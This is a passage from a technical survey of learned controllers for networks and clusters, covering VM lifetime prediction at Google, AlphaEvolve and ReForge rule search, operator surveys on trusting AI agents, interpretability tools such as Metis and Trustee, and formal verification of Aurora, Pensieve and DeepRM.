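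There appears to be no published report of Decima, or a direct successor, running in production. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) still described a "significant gap" between RL schedulers and practical deployment. To narrow that gap, it proposed fitting a decision tree to Decima's choices. The tree at first copied Decima's poor schedule for one job, but further training on unusual cases corrected the error. *Learning to Score* (2026) cites safety concerns about RL agents in production and uses RL only to tune the weights of an existing scheduler.

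Decima's specialization to one workload is another obstacle. Mao and colleagues note that such a policy is hard to apply in systems such as Borg, which manages Google's data centres, because they run many kinds of application at once.

### Predicting how long a virtual machine will run

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines (VMs), which behave like separate computers but usually share a physical machine, the host. An allocator picks a host for each new VM, and poor choices waste capacity. Suppose a VM needs 8 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Host A has 10 cores and 40 GB free, and host B has 10 cores and 10 GB free. Placing the VM on host A would leave 2 cores and 32 GB free, and few later VMs could use so much memory with so few cores. Engineers call such leftover capacity stranded. Placing the VM on host B would leave 2 cores and 2 GB free there and keep host A available for a VM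 that needs more memory.

How long VMs run also matters, because operators need empty hosts for very large VMs and for software updates, and one long-running VM among dozens of short ones can keep a host occupied for months. VMs behave regularly enough for predictions to help. In 2017 Microsoft researchers reported in *Resource Central* that the past behavior of VMs on the company's Azure cloud accurately predicted their future behavior. Their system supplies such predictions to Azure's management software.

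*Coach* (2025) studied more than a million Azure VMs and found that many had complementary daily patterns of use, with some busiest at noon and others at night. An allocator that can predict these patterns can promise the VMs on a host more capacity in total than the host has, because they rarely need it all at once. But promising extra processor time alone can cause a shortage of memory or network capacity.

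Predicting a VM's lifetime only once, when it starts, is risky because even rare errors can affect many hosts. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 1% of the VMs that a predictor labels short-lived actually run for months. If a host has 70 VMs with that label, the probability that at least one of them is long-lived is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50%. Microsoft's *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (2023) had relied on one-time predictions. Its most efficient algorithm got worse quickly as predictions became less accurate, so Microsoft deployed a version that tolerated errors better but gained less.

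Ling and colleagues, who work at Google, instead update the prediction while the VM runs. Their model estimates

E(Tᵣ | Tᵤ)

which is the expected remaining lifetime, Tᵣ, of a VM that has already run for time Tᵤ. For one group of VMs, the expected lifetime was 0.2 days at the start, but those still running after a day could expect 4 more days, and those still running after a week could expect 10 more. Most VMs in such a group stop quickly, so survival is itself evidence that a VM is one of the long-lived ones.

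The version that Google deployed, NILAS, calculates how much later a host would become empty if it accepted the new VM:

ΔT = max(expected exit of the new VM − expected exit of the host's last VM, 0)

If the host's last VM should exit in 5 hours and the new one in 6 hours and 10 minutes, ΔT is 70 minutes. A new VM that should exit within 5 hours would not delay the host. NILAS groups these delays into ranges and prefers hosts in the lowest range.

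Borg's allocator compares hosts by one criterion at a time, moving to the next only to break a tie. Google placed ΔT near the end of this list, just above the score for tight packing. A wrong prediction therefore can't override more important goals, such as spreading a service over machines that are unlikely to fail together.

When a VM runs longer than predicted, NILAS moves its estimate of when the host will empty to a later time and stops treating the host as nearly empty. This makes NILAS more likely to place other long-running VMs there, and if some of those also run longer than predicted, the host may never empty. The full LAVA algorithm therefore fills gaps with VMs that it expects to run for at most about a tenth as long as the host's longest-running ones. Google has tested LAVA in simulation, where it increased the share of empty hosts by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared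 with 6.1 for NILAS and 5.0 for Google's version of Microsoft's most efficient algorithm.

Google first tested NILAS in production with A/B tests in three groups of hosts, where the share of empty hosts rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. After Google rolled it out to all hosts for one type of VM, the increase was about 4 points. In one group, stranded processor capacity fell by 3% and stranded memory by 2%, though the margins of error were wide. Ling and colleagues estimate that a lasting one-point increase in the share of empty hosts can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity.

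The team had early versions working in simulation soon after the project began in 2020, but NILAS entered production only in early 2024. Most of the work went into making the system acceptable to operate. Google required a model that engineers could interpret and explain, so the team chose decision trees. Nobody would read all 2,000 trees, but engineers can see which inputs matter most. The model is part of Borg's program and goes through the same gradual rollout as any other code change. Running it on separate servers would have made Borg depend on machines that Borg manages. Each prediction takes only 9 microseconds, so Borg can repeat predictions often. Engineers retrain the model about once a month.

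As in Fugu, the learned part only supplies forecasts. The allocator's rules remain visible, and engineers can compare every prediction with what later happened.

### AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg

Google has also used language models to change one of Borg's rules directly. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, treats the rule as a program and searches for a better one. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the search:

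1. Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write an evaluation function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluation function runs the new program. Small tests can eliminate faulty or weak versions before the longer tests begin.
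5. The database stores the program and its score, and the search returns to step 2. It keeps a variety of good programs, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

A controller that a language model writes as code is still learned, but engineers can read its rule. AlphaEvolve changed the formula that Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, uses to decide which machines a job should prefer. According to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), AlphaEvolve scored candidate formulas in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and Google then deployed the best one on all its clusters.

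Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule mainly reduces stranded resources. The 0.7% figure comes from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, but Google has good reason to measure its own capacity accurately.

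Google DeepMind says that readable code, besides performing well, is easy to deploy and lets engineers interpret it, debug it and predict its behavior. These are reasons to prefer a rule written as code to a deep RL policy. If Decima repeatedly gave some jobs too many executors, engineers could inspect its inputs and outputs, but they would not know which of its 12,736 parameters to change. With a formula, they can follow the calculation line by line.

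Google has since used AlphaEvolve for other infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for deciding what a cache should discard in two days instead of months. It also reports better rules for reorganizing stored data in Google's Spanner database, which reduced extra writes by 20%. Among the systems of this kind that *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* compares, AlphaEvolve is the only one with reported production use.

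Using a language model to search for a better rule isn't especially slow. In *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025), a model improved a rule for placing VMs over 200 to 300 rounds of about two minutes each, or roughly 7 to 10 hours. The tests replayed requests recorded at Huawei's cloud business and compared the rule with BestFit, a simple heuristic that picks the fullest suitable server.

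### ReForge

AlphaEvolve's search ends when engineers select a rule, but workloads and networks continue to change. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) has a language model keep revising an adaptive bitrate (ABR) controller as the controller encounters new networks. The model writes the rules that decide which of five existing algorithms chooses the version of the next video chunk, and the player never has to call the model. Three of the algorithms are neural networks, including Pensieve, and the others are RobustMPC and FDASH, a heuristic based on the buffer level and throughput.

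A rule might give control to RobustMPC if throughput is high and the buffer is low. "High" and "low" are matters of degree. If throughput counts as high to a degree of 0.8 and the buffer as low to a degree of 0.5, the rule has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The algorithm with the strongest rule takes over, with some limits to prevent constant switching.

When a new network appears, ReForge records 16 viewing sessions on it and replays them with each algorithm. The language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiment, receives the results for every network so far and writes a complete new set of rules. The rules then have to pass these steps:

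1. A program checks that the rules are valid, for example that every algorithm they name exists.
2. A simulator plays 8,192 sessions on each network with the new rules and the same sessions with the current ones. These sessions use different random numbers from the results that the language model saw.
3. The average score over all networks must rise by at least 0.01.
4. On each individual network, the score must be no more than 0.01 below the best that any deployed rules have achieved there.
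5. If the new rules pass, they replace the current ones. Otherwise ReForge discards them, and the language model can try again, up to five times per network or until it fails twice in a row.

Step 4 compares a revision's score with the best past score rather than the current one, so small losses can't add up over many revisions. Step 3 filters out changes that barely help. With seven networks, a revision that improves only one must raise its score there by at least 0.07. In one run, the test rejected four revisions in a row because each helped only a fast 5G network, and by too little. The language model later combined the 5G change with changes for two other networks, and the combined revision passed.

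He and Liu began with five collections of traces, two of them from Puffer, and added four networks one at a time. Their score is the simple QoE formula from Pensieve, averaged over chunks:

| Controller | Five initial collections | 4G | 5G | WiFi | Norwegian 3G | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.584 | 2.291 | 1.179 | 1.767 | −0.465 | 1.410 |
| First rules, never revised | 1.583 | 2.336 | 1.433 | 1.626 | −0.465 | 1.427 |
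| RobustMPC | 1.368 | 2.766 | 3.808 | 2.156 | −0.592 | 1.664 |
| ReForge | 1.581 | 2.701 | 3.829 | 2.117 | −0.405 | 1.794 |

Pensieve did well on the initial collections, where it was trained, and badly on 5G. RobustMPC had the opposite strengths. ReForge came close to the better of the two in every column and beat both on 5G and in Norway. Its advantage thus comes mainly from choosing when to use each algorithm, and it can only do what at least one of the five would do. Picking the best of the five for each network with hindsight would score 1.861, while the best possible choices would score 2.123.

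The acceptance test contributed a great deal. He and Liu also tried a small neural network as the selector and retrained it 24 times. Every retrained version did better on the newest network but worse on at least one of the initial collections, so the test rejected all of them. Without the test, the neural network's score on the initial collections dropped from 1.548 to 1.436. The language model contributed less, since random changes to the rules reached 1.771 under the same test. However, each round of random changes took 83 minutes, compared with 2.6 minutes with the language model.

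A trial with a real video player on artificially limited connections gave the same ranking. ReForge scored 2.519, RobustMPC 2.309 and Pensieve 1.856. ReForge stalled for an average of 0.7 seconds per session, compared with 1.9 seconds for RobustMPC. The trial ran only 27 sessions per controller, too few to establish how often rare stalls occur.

### Reading a rule and testing it

Readable code makes a controller easier to inspect and repair. The ReForge run with the four rejections ended with seven rules, and an engineer can see which one called RobustMPC and change it without touching the others. A similar change to a neural network might alter every decision, as happened with the retrained selector.

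Code written by a language model can still take effort to understand when it is long, and AlphaEvolve can work on programs of hundreds of lines. Engineers also can't rely on the model's own description of its code. When He and Liu asked three models to write the first rules from the same measurements, two produced rules that the measurements didn't support, or code that didn't compute what it was supposed to.

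An engineer can fully understand a rule and still have little idea how well it will perform on a real system. AlphaEvolve and ReForge rely on simulators to estimate this, as Pensieve and Decima did, and any search for high scores will exploit the simulator's errors. For example, moving an executor between Spark jobs takes two or three seconds, and Mao and colleagues found that Decima would learn to move executors too often if the simulator left out this delay. A language model searching for the highest-scoring code in that simulator would probably make the same mistake, although an engineer would be more likely to notice it in code than in a neural network.

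This problem is more serious for some tasks than others. A VM's owner usually decides when it starts and stops, regardless of which host it is on, so a recording of past VMs is a fairly good test of a new allocation rule. Google's simulator also runs Borg's real scheduling code. NILAS gained 6.1 percentage points in simulation and about 4 across Google's hosts, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same hosts and periods.

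Video is harder to simulate because the player's choices affect the throughput it gets. ReForge's simulator replays recorded capacity, as Pensieve's did, and He and Liu acknowledge that a real service would have to estimate that capacity from its download logs. Their test also covers only networks the service has recorded. Gelato did very well for Puffer's viewers but much worse for viewers elsewhere, and readable rules could fail in the same way.

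Live tests would catch such errors, but they can't replace the simulator in ReForge's acceptance test. Even over 8,192 simulated sessions, a controller's average score varies by 0.026 from one set of random numbers to another. The test can detect a difference of 0.01 only because it runs both sets of rules on identical sessions, which is impossible with live viewers. A live test of the same precision would probably need hundreds of thousands of sessions for each version.

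## Why network operators hesitate, and whether explanations help

Engineers can inspect and repair a rule written as code, which is one reason Google prefers such rules. Many learned controllers are neural networks, and researchers often blame their opacity for operators' reluctance to use them. Operators have other reasons, some of which would remain even if every controller could be perfectly explained.

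### Failures that nobody can trace

*Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks*, a short 2023 workshop paper by Rotman, explains why learned algorithms lose performance in production. One reason is that algorithms trained with common methods, including RL, often generalize badly. Rotman and two colleagues trained Pensieve on traces from Belgium. It did well on similar traces, but on traces from Norway it scored worse than a program that chose video versions at random. BBA beat Pensieve in every test where conditions differed from those in Pensieve's training.

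Operators also hesitate because engineers can't trace a neural network's failure to a faulty step and correct it, as they usually can with a heuristic.

Rotman's remaining reason is that modern networks are too varied, and change too quickly, for any set of training data to cover every situation. Designers of heuristics can't foresee everything either, but they can revise the rules later, as Google did with BBR. There is no comparable way to repair a neural network, so gaps in its training are more serious.

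### Who answers for an outage

Operators' incentives also favor caution. Suppose a learned controller lets a company's network carry 1% more data all year but causes one outage of an hour. The extra capacity equals about 88 hours of normal traffic, far more than the outage loses. But people will notice the outage much more than 1% faster downloads, and managers will ask who installed the controller. An engineer can avoid that scrutiny by keeping Cubic. At Google's scale the incentives are different, because recovering 0.7% of the company's computing resources is a large and measurable saving.

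People cause outages too. McGillicuddy (2026), in *AI-Driven NetOps*, quotes a network manager at a large energy company who blamed human error for all of its outages and wanted AI to take over that part of the work. The manager also described a network outage caused by an engineer's faulty firewall rule. Several people had to work together to fix it, and the manager didn't see how AI could have prevented it.

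In *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala predicts that AI agents will make far fewer mistakes than people. If he is right, companies have a good reason to use them, but the lower error rate would do little to reassure an engineer who approved an agent that failed.

### How far network teams let AI act

Two recent surveys asked network teams about this. They cover AI tools for running networks in general, from programs that detect unusual traffic to agents built on language models, so they provide little evidence about learned controllers such as Pensieve.

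McGillicuddy works for the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), which ran its survey in November 2025. Cisco, which sells network equipment, commissioned the other survey from the research firm Omdia, according to the Russian trade report *ИИ-агенты помогают управлять все более сложными сетями* (Открытые системы, 2026).

| | EMA | Cisco and Omdia |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | September 2026 |
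| Respondents | 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe | 1,000 IT and network managers worldwide |
| Size of employer | At least 1,000 staff | At least 500 staff |
| Most permissive answer | 48% want AI to act extensively without human involvement | 24% accept AI acting with no human oversight |
| More cautious answer | 50% want this for low-risk operations only | 56% accept a highly autonomous role if a person approves the actions |

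EMA asked how far each organization was "ready to allow" its AI tools to act without human involvement, but the answer options began with "We want to" or "We don't want to". The results therefore reflect what respondents want at least as much as what they are ready to do now.

Only 31% of EMA's respondents completely trusted their AI tools' insights, while 64% somewhat trusted them. Of those with complete trust, 69% wanted AI to act extensively on its own, compared with 48% of all respondents. Still, most of the respondents who wanted this did not completely trust their tools' insights. About 47% of all respondents said their tools gave false or mistaken insights somewhat or very often, and engineers and architects noticed these mistakes more often than managers did.

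Workload may explain part of this. In the Cisco survey, the average organization received about 4,100 alerts a day, roughly half of them about the network. One specialist could close about 21 a day, so handling every network alert would take around 100 specialists. Staff closed 46% of alerts without investigating them, and for those alerts even an error-prone agent may be better than no investigation.

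Cisco's headline figure was that 80% of respondents were comfortable with a "high or fully autonomous role" for AI. Most of that 80% would still require a person to approve the AI's actions, which many people wouldn't call autonomy. In answer to another question, 82% of respondents said they would let AI make some kinds of change on its own. The share willing to let AI act without approval is therefore 24% or 82%, depending on the wording of the question.

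The survey's figure for actual use is also uncertain. Desmond reports that 51% of respondents use agents that take corrective action on live networks. But Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a preview of the results, in one place describes the 51% as a share of organizations that already use AI. Europa Press' *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes con agentes* (2026) reports that 75% of respondents use AI in network operations, so on that reading the share using such agents would be about 38% of the whole sample. The preview also gives the number of respondents as 1,396, not 1,000.

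Other accounts suggest that agents still do little of the work. NetBrain, another vendor, quotes an estimate by the research firm Gartner that in early 2026 agents were the most common approach for less than 1% of what Gartner calls network runtime activities. This estimate and Cisco's 51% could both be right, because a company with one agent adjusting its office WiFi would count towards Cisco's figure. LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) reports that agents still mainly advise network teams, who trust them but verify their work, although autonomous systems are gaining ground.

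EMA's interviews fit that description. A network architect at a large retailer called AI decisions on configuration changes "a big no-no" but thought AI could usefully check the network before and after a change. Another, at a media company, wanted AI to find the problem and suggest a solution, but wasn't ready to let it make the repair unsupervised.

Surveys paid for by vendors are useful mainly as evidence of attitudes. Cisco, which sells a platform of AI agents for network management, stated in its preview that "The Autonomy Consensus Already Happened". Gigamon and Broadcom, which sell network-monitoring products, distribute copies of EMA's report. Findings that make these products harder to sell, such as the frequent errors and the demand for human approval, are more convincing than forecasts of rapid adoption. Results also depend on who answers. In EMA's survey, 86% of executives said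 their network staff used vendors' AI features all the time, compared with 72% of engineers and architects.

### Metis

Researchers have mainly responded to distrust by turning neural networks into something people can read. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, built a tool called Metis that fits a decision tree to a controller's choices. Applied to Pensieve, it works as follows:

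1. Metis records what Pensieve observes and which version it chooses, then trains a tree on this record. When the tree chooses differently, it reaches situations that are missing from the record. Pensieve takes over from there, and Metis adds its choices to the record. This repeats until the tree stays close to Pensieve's behavior.
2. Metis selects examples from the record again, favoring situations where a bad choice would be costly, and retrains the tree.
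3. It removes branches that add little accuracy. Pensieve's full tree had up to 1,000 leaves, the end points at which a tree gives its answer, and the final one had 200.
4. Operators run the tree in place of the neural network.

In step 2, the chance of selecting a situation s is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward expected if Pensieve continues from that situation, and min Q(s, a) is the total expected after the worst possible next choice. With an almost empty buffer, the two values might be 10 and −20, a difference of 30. With plenty of video buffered, they might be 10 and 7, a difference of 3. The first situation would then be ten times as likely to enter the training data. This step improved QoE on 73% of the traces, although the median gain was only 1.5%.

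The final tree made the same choice as Pensieve 84.3% of the time, and its average QoE was within 0.6% of Pensieve's. Meng and colleagues also converted AuTO, an RL program that schedules transfers in data centres. That tree matched 93.6% of AuTO's decisions about long transfers and performed less than 2% worse. The trees were also far lighter. On a 1.2 Mbps connection, Pensieve's neural network added more than 9 seconds to a web page's load time, while the tree made from it added 0.06 seconds.

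Meng and colleagues saw that the tree's top branches depended on the bitrate of the previous chunk, so they connected that input directly to the output of Pensieve's neural network. After retraining, average QoE was 5.1% higher.

Other researchers had reported that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six bitrates, 1.2 and 2.85 Mbps, and Meng and colleagues also studied this fault. On a steady 3 Mbps link, the best choice was always 2.85 Mbps, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1.85 and 4.3 Mbps. BBA settled on 2.85 Mbps. Meng and colleagues suspect that four bitrates worked fairly well, so training reinforced them until Pensieve abandoned the other two.

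To fix this, they added more examples of the neglected bitrates to the tree's training data. The new tree scored about 1% higher than Pensieve on average, a gain they consider significant for a service as large as YouTube. The tree was useful mainly for the repair, because anyone could have found the fault by counting Pensieve's choices, without an explanation of them.

Decision trees are less suitable for programs that plan routes across a whole network. For those programs, Metis scores how much each link in a route matters to the overall plan. Meng and colleagues tested whether the scores could help an operator who has to move traffic off its planned route. In 750 comparisons between two alternative routes, the scores identified the faster one in 72% of cases, and another 19% were close to the predicted pattern.

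However, Meng and colleagues did all of this themselves and did not test Metis with network operators. They expected operators to spot the occasional wrong explanation easily, which may be optimistic for a tree with 200 leaves. They also acknowledged that decision trees can't faithfully copy neural networks with internal memory, and that the method might not work for much larger networks.

### Trustee

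Explanations can also reveal that a model deserves less trust than its test results suggest. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) examined published models that classify network traffic, for example by looking for signs of an attack. These models don't control anything, but operators must similarly decide whether to rely on them. Jacobs and colleagues define trust in a model as being comfortable with handing control to it.

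The tool Trustee takes any trained model and its training data and produces a decision tree with a report on possible problems. Different samples of the data can lead to different trees, so Trustee builds several and keeps the one that agrees most with the others on average. This makes accidents of sampling less likely to mislead an operator.

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee to look for three problems in the models:

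- **Shortcuts.** If every attack in the training data came from the same computer, for example, a model could score very well by recognizing that computer and learn nothing about attacks.
- **Spurious correlations.** A model may rely on a pattern that happens to hold in the training data but has no real connection to the answer.
- **Unfamiliar data.** A model may fail on traffic that differs from its training data.

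They found evidence of all three in published models. A high test score can hide such problems because the test data often come from the same collection as the training data and contain the same accidental patterns. Most of the same researchers, including Willinger and Ferreira, argue in the editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* that AI is causing a credibility crisis in networking.

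Trustee can show that a model is untrustworthy by finding a single shortcut, but Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding none doesn't show that the model can be trusted.

### Do explanations earn trust?

Operators say that they want explanations. In the Cisco survey, 69% demanded detailed explanations of what agents do. EMA asked how vendors could best earn trust:

| What vendors could provide | Share choosing it |
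|---|---|
| Openness about lessons learned, mistakes and breakthroughs | 56% |
| The data source behind each insight | 50% |
| Charts or decision trees showing how the AI reached it | 47% |
| A way to confirm it manually from the data | 45% |
| Confidence scores | 43% |
| An explanation in ordinary language | 41% |

The most popular answer was about the vendor's honesty, not the AI's reasoning. Evidence that an engineer can check also ranked above a written explanation. A language model can write a fluent explanation even when its conclusion is wrong.

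In EMA's *A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026), McGillicuddy adds that many people who trusted their tools knew the tools often made mistakes, and suggests that trust can survive errors that are easy to detect. People who trusted AI most were more likely to ask for charts of its reasoning. But this is only a correlation. Good charts may build trust, or people who already trust a tool may be more interested in how it works.

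A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give network engineers the same set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the engineers. They would then compare how often each group accepts good recommendations and rejects bad ones. If explanations made engineers accept more good and bad recommendations alike, trust would rise while the network became less safe. Neither EMA's survey nor the tests of Metis can detect this.

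Simplified copies can lead operators to misplace their trust. If only 1 decision in 100 can cause a stall, a tree could match the neural network on the other 99 and still be wrong about every decision that matters. Facebook's linear formula, for example, came close to its neural network on average but did noticeably worse in bad sessions. Metis reduces this risk by giving more weight to situations where a wrong decision does more harm, but its 84.3% figure doesn't show where the mismatches occur.

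The danger is greatest when the neural network stays in control and the tree is used only to explain it, because engineers may then approve behavior that the network doesn't have. If the tree itself runs, as Meng and colleagues recommend, engineers at least read the rule that makes the decisions.

Operators also already run networks whose behavior no one can fully explain. The retailer in EMA's interviews had more than 200,000 duplicate network addresses and 40,000 sites that were supposed to be identical but weren't, because people kept changing cables and adding unauthorized equipment. Engineers' confidence in older algorithms probably comes largely from experience, which an explanation can't supply for a new controller. Rotman points out that some of these algorithms have been in use for decades and have survived very bad conditions.

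It can make repairs much faster, though. Metis builds a new tree for Pensieve in less than 40 seconds, whereas retraining the neural network takes at least four hours and may not remove the fault.

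## Proving properties of a learned controller before use

Metis and Trustee can reveal faults in a neural network, but they can't rule faults out. Laboratory tests can't either, because they cover only the conditions somebody thought to try. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range, even if the range contains infinitely many inputs. Researchers have proved such properties for Aurora, Pensieve and a scheduler called DeepRM, but have also found that these controllers violate several requirements that seem too obvious to need checking.

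### A property for Aurora

While delay is steady and no packets are lost, a congestion controller should not keep lowering its sending rate. To prove this, engineers have to restate it in terms of the numbers that enter and leave the neural network. After each change of rate, Aurora measures three things:

- the latency gradient, g, which is how fast delay is rising or falling
- the latency ratio, r, which is the current delay divided by the lowest so far
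- the sending ratio, s, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived

The neural network receives the last ten values of each, 30 numbers in total, and outputs one number, y. Aurora raises its rate if y is positive, lowers it if y is negative and keeps it if y is zero. For a single decision, the requirement becomes:

if −0.01 ≤ gᵢ ≤ 0.01, 1 ≤ rᵢ ≤ 1.01 and sᵢ = 1 for i = 1, …, 10, then y ≥ 0

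On a path with a minimum delay of 100 milliseconds, the condition on r allows delays of up to 101 milliseconds. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, looks for an input that meets the conditions but makes y negative. Any such input is a counterexample, a specific situation in which the controller misbehaves. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### How a proof works

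A toy network with one input, x, and two neurons, a and b, is enough to show the method:

a = max(0, x + 0.5)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − 2b

The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is the activation function. It replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x is a delay measurement between 0 and 1, and the aim is to prove that y is never negative. Nobody can test every value of x, but a verifier can pass the whole interval through the network at once:

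| x | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

Interval bounds can be too loose to prove a true property, as in the top row, where the lower bound for y is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. That bound combines the smallest a, which occurs at x = 0, with the largest b, which occurs at x = 1, but x can't be both at once. Cutting the interval in half gives tighter bounds, which show that y can't fall below 0 in either half. This proves the property for the full range, because interval bounds never prove a false property.

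Marabou, the verifier used in the studies of Aurora, can give exact answers. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed which of these each neuron does, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. Each neuron doubles the number of possible combinations, so Aurora's 48 neurons have 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion. A verifier can usually discard most of them early, but in the worst case every extra neuron doubles the work.

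Verifying several decisions in a row is harder still, because each decision changes the sending rate and therefore the next measurements. To check two decisions, the verifier needs two copies of the neural network, which raises the worst case from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁹⁶ combinations. It must also link the copies so that the second receives the first one's history shifted by one step, with one new measurement added.

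### The first checks

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented what they believed was the first formal verification of controllers trained by deep RL. They wrote requirements for situations where the right decision is obvious, and used a tool called Verily to check whether the controllers met them.

Pensieve failed both of its requirements. It did not always request the lowest-quality version when the buffer was nearly empty and downloads were slow, or the highest when the buffer was well filled, downloads were fast and one chunk was left to play. In 55 of the counterexamples to the second requirement, it requested the lowest-quality version.

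DeepRM divides processors and memory among waiting jobs. Verily proved that DeepRM always starts a single large job when the whole system is free. But when half the resources were free and five small jobs were waiting, DeepRM sometimes started none of them, and when nothing was free, it sometimes tried to start a job. Some of DeepRM's inputs seem to be only for display, yet changing them alone could cause a bad decision.

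Kazak and colleagues also used Verily to check whether a congestion controller named Custard could stay forever at a rate far below the link's capacity when it was the only sender. Verily found no case in which it could. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper they cite for Custard, calls the controller Aurora.

### whiRL

Two years later, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, checked longer sequences of decisions with a successor called whiRL. A search over a limited number of steps can't directly show that something never happens, so whiRL looks for loops. If a few decisions bring the controller back to an earlier state and none of them was the required one, the controller can repeat them forever. These were the results for Aurora:

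| Conditions | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low, steady delay and no loss | Eventually change the rate | No violation found in up to 10 steps |
| Low, steady delay and no loss | Eventually raise the rate | Violated |
| Low, steady delay and at least half of packets lost | Lower the rate immediately | Violated |
| Low, steady delay and at least half of packets lost | Eventually lower the rate | No violation found in up to 8 steps |

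Aurora therefore fails the requirement stated at the beginning of this section. In the counterexample, it keeps lowering its rate on a nearly perfect link until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. whiRL found a case in which Aurora kept its rate unchanged despite heavy loss with low delay, a combination that can occur where routers have very short queues.

The last of these checks took longer as the sequences grew. It took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. With nine steps, whiRL had no answer after 24 hours.

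Pensieve again did badly in good conditions. For videos of 12 to 36 seconds, whiRL found cases in which every chunk arrived quickly but Pensieve kept requesting the lowest-quality version. It found no case in which Pensieve kept requesting higher-quality versions while downloads were slow. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the large penalty for stalls in Pensieve's reward explains both results.

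Checks run during training showed that Aurora satisfied two of the four requirements both after the first of seven training episodes and at the end, but never satisfied the other two. More training of the same kind would probably not have helped it satisfy them, so a designer would have to change the reward or the training conditions, or add a rule that overrides the neural network.

### Proofs for runs of any length

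A search that finds no violation within eight steps could still miss one that takes nine. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) removed this limit in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* with whiRL 2.0, which uses k-induction. For Aurora, the verifier searches for a sequence of k decisions, from any starting point, during which conditions stay excellent and the rate never rises. If none exists, Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every k decisions while those conditions last.

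whiRL 2.0 proved this for k = 2 within a few seconds. It also proved that under heavy loss Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions, which took about four and a half hours.

The proof about raising the rate contradicts the earlier counterexample, in which Aurora kept lowering its rate in excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues do not say why. The two teams may have trained separate copies of Aurora, or used different limits for what counts as excellent. Either would explain the contradiction, because a proof applies only to one set of weights and one range of inputs. A company that retrained its controller every day, as Puffer did with Fugu, would have to repeat every proof.

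whiRL 2.0 showed that the earlier counterexamples for DeepRM were typical. When the queue contains five identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second one above waiting, however busy the machines are. This explains why it selects jobs to start even when no resources are free. A few failed tests would not have shown how general the fault was.

The tool can also measure the size of a fault. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate on an excellent link, and whiRL 2.0 can find how large a single decrease can be by repeating the check with different limits.

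### Using disagreement to choose a controller

Amir and his co-authors also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward, then searched for the loss conditions under which each copy failed to slow down. In some copies, failure depended on how much the sending ratio had varied, and in others on how high it was. The copies had learned different rules, which could not be seen from their rewards in training.

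Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, turned such differences into a way of predicting generalization. They assume that controllers that work well on unfamiliar inputs make similar decisions, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. For two neural networks, N₁ and N₂, the verifier finds the largest disagreement over a chosen range of inputs, Ψ:

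D(N₁, N₂) = max |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| for x in Ψ

The method searches for the largest difference between two networks' outputs by repeatedly checking whether any input makes them differ by at least a certain amount, and raising or lowering that amount after each check. Each network's score is the average of its largest differences from the others. The method removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats. For example, if networks A and B differ by at most 2, A and C by 9, and B and C by 10, their scores are 5.5, 6 and 9.5, so C is removed first.

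The team trained more than 100 Aurora agents with starting rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, and kept 16 that did well in those conditions. It then tested the 16 on links with short queues, where they could start at up to 8 times capacity and lose most of their packets. Only 7 did well. The method had no access to these test results, but it removed all 9 agents that failed. It also removed 4 of the 7 good ones, which matters little to an operator who needs only one controller.

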